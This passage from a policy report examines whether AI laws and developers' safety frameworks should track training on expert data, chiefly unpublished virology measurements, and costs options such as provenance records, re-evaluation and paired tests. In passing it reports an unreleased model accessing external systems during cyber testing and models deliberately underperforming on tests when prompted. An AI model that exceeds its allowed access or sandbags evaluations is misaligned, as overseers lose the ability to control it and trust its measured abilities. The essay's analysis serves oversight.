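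New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same thresholds and triggers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the annual independent audit sets Illinois apart. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. If those standards do not mention expert data, the auditor has no particular reason to look for it.

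### The developers' own frameworks

The laws focus on capability partly because the developers' frameworks did so first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. An update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable can trigger a new assessment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during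 internal cyber testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on Risk Reports, with provisions for external review, instead of these fixed triggers. Since late April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request an external review and approve the reviewers.

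Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for another assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities. It also covers large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

All three companies organise their frameworks around what a model can do, and none makes the purchase of a dataset a trigger in itself. A time-based trigger for testing would eventually catch the effects of a new dataset, but an internal model could have the new ability for months before then. SB 53 requires all three companies to address the risks of internal use.

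### Why compute thresholds miss expert data

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The usual estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights. Training a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens of expert data therefore takes about

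6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

or 0.006% of the threshold. A developer would need nearly 17,000 datasets of that size to reach the threshold on expert data alone. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but the expert data would still account for only 0.06% of it.

Reinforcement learning can use even less compute. Suppose the same model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 expert-written tasks and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 80 million tokens in all. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the total is about 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0006% of the threshold.

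The three state laws do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. This hardly matters for a general model already far above the threshold, because there is no higher threshold. The important question is then whether the developer considers the model substantially modified.

Smaller models can stay below the threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1% of the threshold, and a billion more tokens of virology would add almost nothing to that total. The laws also cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained only on viral proteins would be exempt at any size. Yet the filtering experiments on biological models provide the best evidence that hazardous data creates hazardous ability.

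Compute thresholds are still useful, even though they don't measure what a model has learned. They make it easy to identify the few companies whose models are most capable overall, and they spare small developers the paperwork.

### Would tracking give earlier warning?

A developer has to negotiate for a dataset before training on it. If the developer notified a regulator at that point, the regulator could respond weeks or months before any model had the new skill. The developer and regulator could agree to leave out the riskiest records, train only a restricted model on the data, or keep the work in a secure environment. After training, the developer has fewer options. Reliably removing knowledge from a model is difficult, and anyone who steals the weights gets that knowledge too.

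General trends can also give early warning, without anyone disclosing a dataset. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he told Congress that advanced cyber skills "should not have come as a surprise". In early 2025, researchers extrapolated past scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, to predict a rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos.

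This is good evidence that outsiders can forecast broad skills, but weaker evidence that they can forecast narrow ones. Forecasters had years of programming scores, but there may be no such record of how well models predict which mutations help a particular virus escape antibodies. A licensed dataset could produce a sudden jump in that ability while a model's overall biology scores stayed on trend.

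Tracking could also falsely reassure a regulator that saw no hazardous datasets on the list, because models became good at cybersecurity and practical virology with no known help from customers' data. Developers might also switch to sources the rule did not cover. If the rule applied only to licensed data, a company could hire a virologist to write tasks or make the measurements in its own laboratory. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the data contains, however the developer obtained it.

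### Can tests miss unpublished knowledge?

The best argument against tracking expert data is that a test can detect a dangerous skill wherever a model acquired it, including from sources nobody thought to track. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs scored 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded it by about 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of around 61%. The institute could measure this without a list of the models' training data.

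But a test measures only the skills its designers thought to include. A tester who relied on virology questions would have missed Claude's unusual ability to predict protein sequences. The tester would have known to look for it after seeing a record that Anthropic had trained on protein sequences.

Unpublished measurements make testing a model harder, because the tester may not know the answers. An outside biologist can ask the model whether a mutation weakens an antibody's binding to a virus, but may need a laboratory experiment to check the prediction, while the company that sold the data already has the result.

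Tests can also understate a model's ability, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It also found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, although by December 2025 it had seen no evidence of models trying to do this spontaneously. Meserole adds that many public cybersecurity tests are approaching saturation, the point at which models score too highly for the results to distinguish them.

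These problems mostly call for better tests, not a register of data. But the strongest reason to keep a register is that it would lead to better tests, by showing testers which abilities to examine and who has the answers.

### Is customers' data important enough to track?

No public evidence shows that customers' confidential data has made a general model more dangerous. Other sources seem able to explain most of the improvement in biology, cybersecurity and law.

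Supporters of tracking can fairly answer that the evidence is missing partly because developers disclose so little. If nobody records which datasets each model was trained on, outsiders can't measure the effect. But that argument would justify tracking almost anything, so a rule that covers a particular kind of data needs a further reason.

There is a reason to track functional data on dangerous viruses, the laboratory measurements at the top of the proposed biosecurity levels. This data is hazardous, expensive to produce and hard for a model to infer from public text. Records from cybersecurity customers are also sensitive, but a developer can replace so many of them with public software that tracking them would miss most of a model's cybersecurity skill. Legal files are neither hazardous in this way nor hard to replace.

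A narrow rule would also keep the number of notices manageable. At the pace of micro1's recent deals, a rule covering all expert data would produce about 400 notices a year from that supplier alone, nearly all about ordinary office work. A regulator with a few biologists could easily miss an important notice among them.

### Trade secrets and free speech

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data law. The company argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also claimed that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too (PPC Land, *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*).

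The claim is plausible for expert data, because a developer that found an unusually useful archive would not want its competitors to contact the seller. But the court did not find xAI's own case strong enough to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder to show that the law forces companies to reveal secrets. But the two companies' summaries were so general that they are poor evidence of how much a more detailed rule would burden developers.

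xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. This could matter far more than the dispute over secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, explains that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A lawyer supporting California's side thought such a ruling unlikely. At that time, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group, expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year.

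Confidential notices would avoid most of the commercial harm. California's SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and keeps summaries of internal risk assessments confidential. Sokhansanj calls the law's trade secret protections a "safety valve", though they also reduce what the public learns. For hazardous biology, publishing the notices would also show thieves which companies held the most dangerous data.

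### Four options for a licensed virology dataset

Suppose a vaccine company licenses a billion tokens of laboratory records to a developer. The records include 60,000 unpublished measurements of how mutations in a coronavirus affect how well antibodies bind to it. The developer wants to add the records near the end of training a trillion-parameter general model. It could keep a record of where the data came from, test the model before and after adding the data, train a second model for comparison, or hire an auditor to check how it uses the data.

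The costs in the table are rough assumptions. Staff cost $200 an hour and auditors $300. A chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Option | Assumed cost | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | $20,000 (100 staff hours) | That the developer has the data, and which models learned from it | Whether the data makes a model dangerous |
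| Re-evaluation when the data arrives | $80,000 (400 staff hours), plus a delay of perhaps three weeks | A jump in the relevant skill, whatever caused it | How much of the jump came from this dataset |
| Paired test | $25,000 for computing, if the developer adds the data late in training | The dataset's marginal contribution | Skill from data that both models share |
| Independent audit | $360,000 a year (five auditors for six weeks) | Use of the data outside the licence, or training on customers' prompts without permission | Danger from training that the contract allows |

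The developer would keep a provenance record listing the seller, the viruses and measurements covered, the licence terms, and every model trained on the data. If a later model were unexpectedly good at predicting antibody escape, investigators could check whether it had been trained on the data. Suppliers such as micro1 would need to provide the same information with any training environment they sell. The record would be incomplete if a developer or supplier lied, but enforcers could punish them for the specific false entry.

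**Re-evaluation when the data arrives.** The vaccine company could hold back 2,000 measurements from the sale. The developer would have the model predict them before and after training, and software could mark the answers. This would cost much less than having experts write a new test.

Using so many measurements would also make the result more precise. If two models each answer about 60% of 280 questions correctly, a difference of up to eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about three points. The real margin would be somewhat wider, since measurements on similar mutations are not independent. The developer should also hold back whole groups of related mutations, so that the model cannot answer correctly by copying the result for a nearly identical mutation.

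If the score rises, other training may have contributed, so the developer would use a paired test to check whether the virology data caused the rise. It would make two copies of the model just before adding the data, then train one on the virology records and the other on a billion tokens of harmless biology. Each run takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,200 chip-hours, and costs about $12,500.

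Suppose the model scored 55% before this training. If the copy trained with harmless biology then scored 57% and the copy trained with virology scored 75%, the virology data added about 18 points. If the copies scored 74% and 75% instead, almost all the improvement came from something else, and restricting the virology data would achieve little. This comparison would give both sides evidence they now lack.

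A paired test is cheap only if the data comes late in training. Repeating a whole training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $208 million on the same assumptions. A developer that mixed the records into pre-training could compare small models instead, but might underestimate the effect, because it grew with model size in the ESM-2 experiments. A paired test also creates the model people are worried about, so the developer would have to run it under tight security and be ready to delete the model.

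**Independent audit.** Since this licence allows training, the auditor would check whether the developer kept to its limits, such as using the data only in the agreed models and deleting copies on time. The auditor could also check promises not to train on other customers' prompts. The conflict between privacy and misuse monitoring would make some of these checks harder, because the developer may no longer have the prompts to compare with its training data.

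An auditor could test whether a model had been trained on a customer's prompts even if the developer had not kept them. The customer would include an invented sentence in its prompts and give the auditor a copy, along with 999 similar sentences it had never sent. If the model had not been trained on the prompts, the planted sentence would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. If planted sentences ranked first in several such tests, that would be strong evidence of a breach. A negative result would prove less, because the developer might have reworded the prompts before training or trained on them too briefly for the model to memorize the sentence.

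The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the Senate already contains much of what such audits would need. It gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. However, the audit covers compliance with the act, which does not prohibit training on customers' data. A developer could bring its promise not to do so within the audit by writing it into its safety framework, which the act requires it to follow.

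For the virology dataset, the provenance record, the re-evaluation and the paired test would together cost about $125,000, excluding the delay. That is less than 1% of the $20 million offered for a drug company's unique data in the earlier example. The record and the re-evaluation should be the minimum for functional data on dangerous viruses. A paired test is worth adding if the re-evaluation shows a sharp rise in the score. The annual audit costs more and mainly protects customers, so customers and developers have more reason to pay for it than a biosecurity regulator does.

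New York may be the easiest place to introduce such a rule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, which could include additional reporting requirements for safety and transparency. The office will also receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal models. It could ask developers to include in those summaries any functional data on dangerous viruses and the results of tests before and after training. No one has tested whether its powers extend that far, and a broad victory for SpaceXAI could narrow them.
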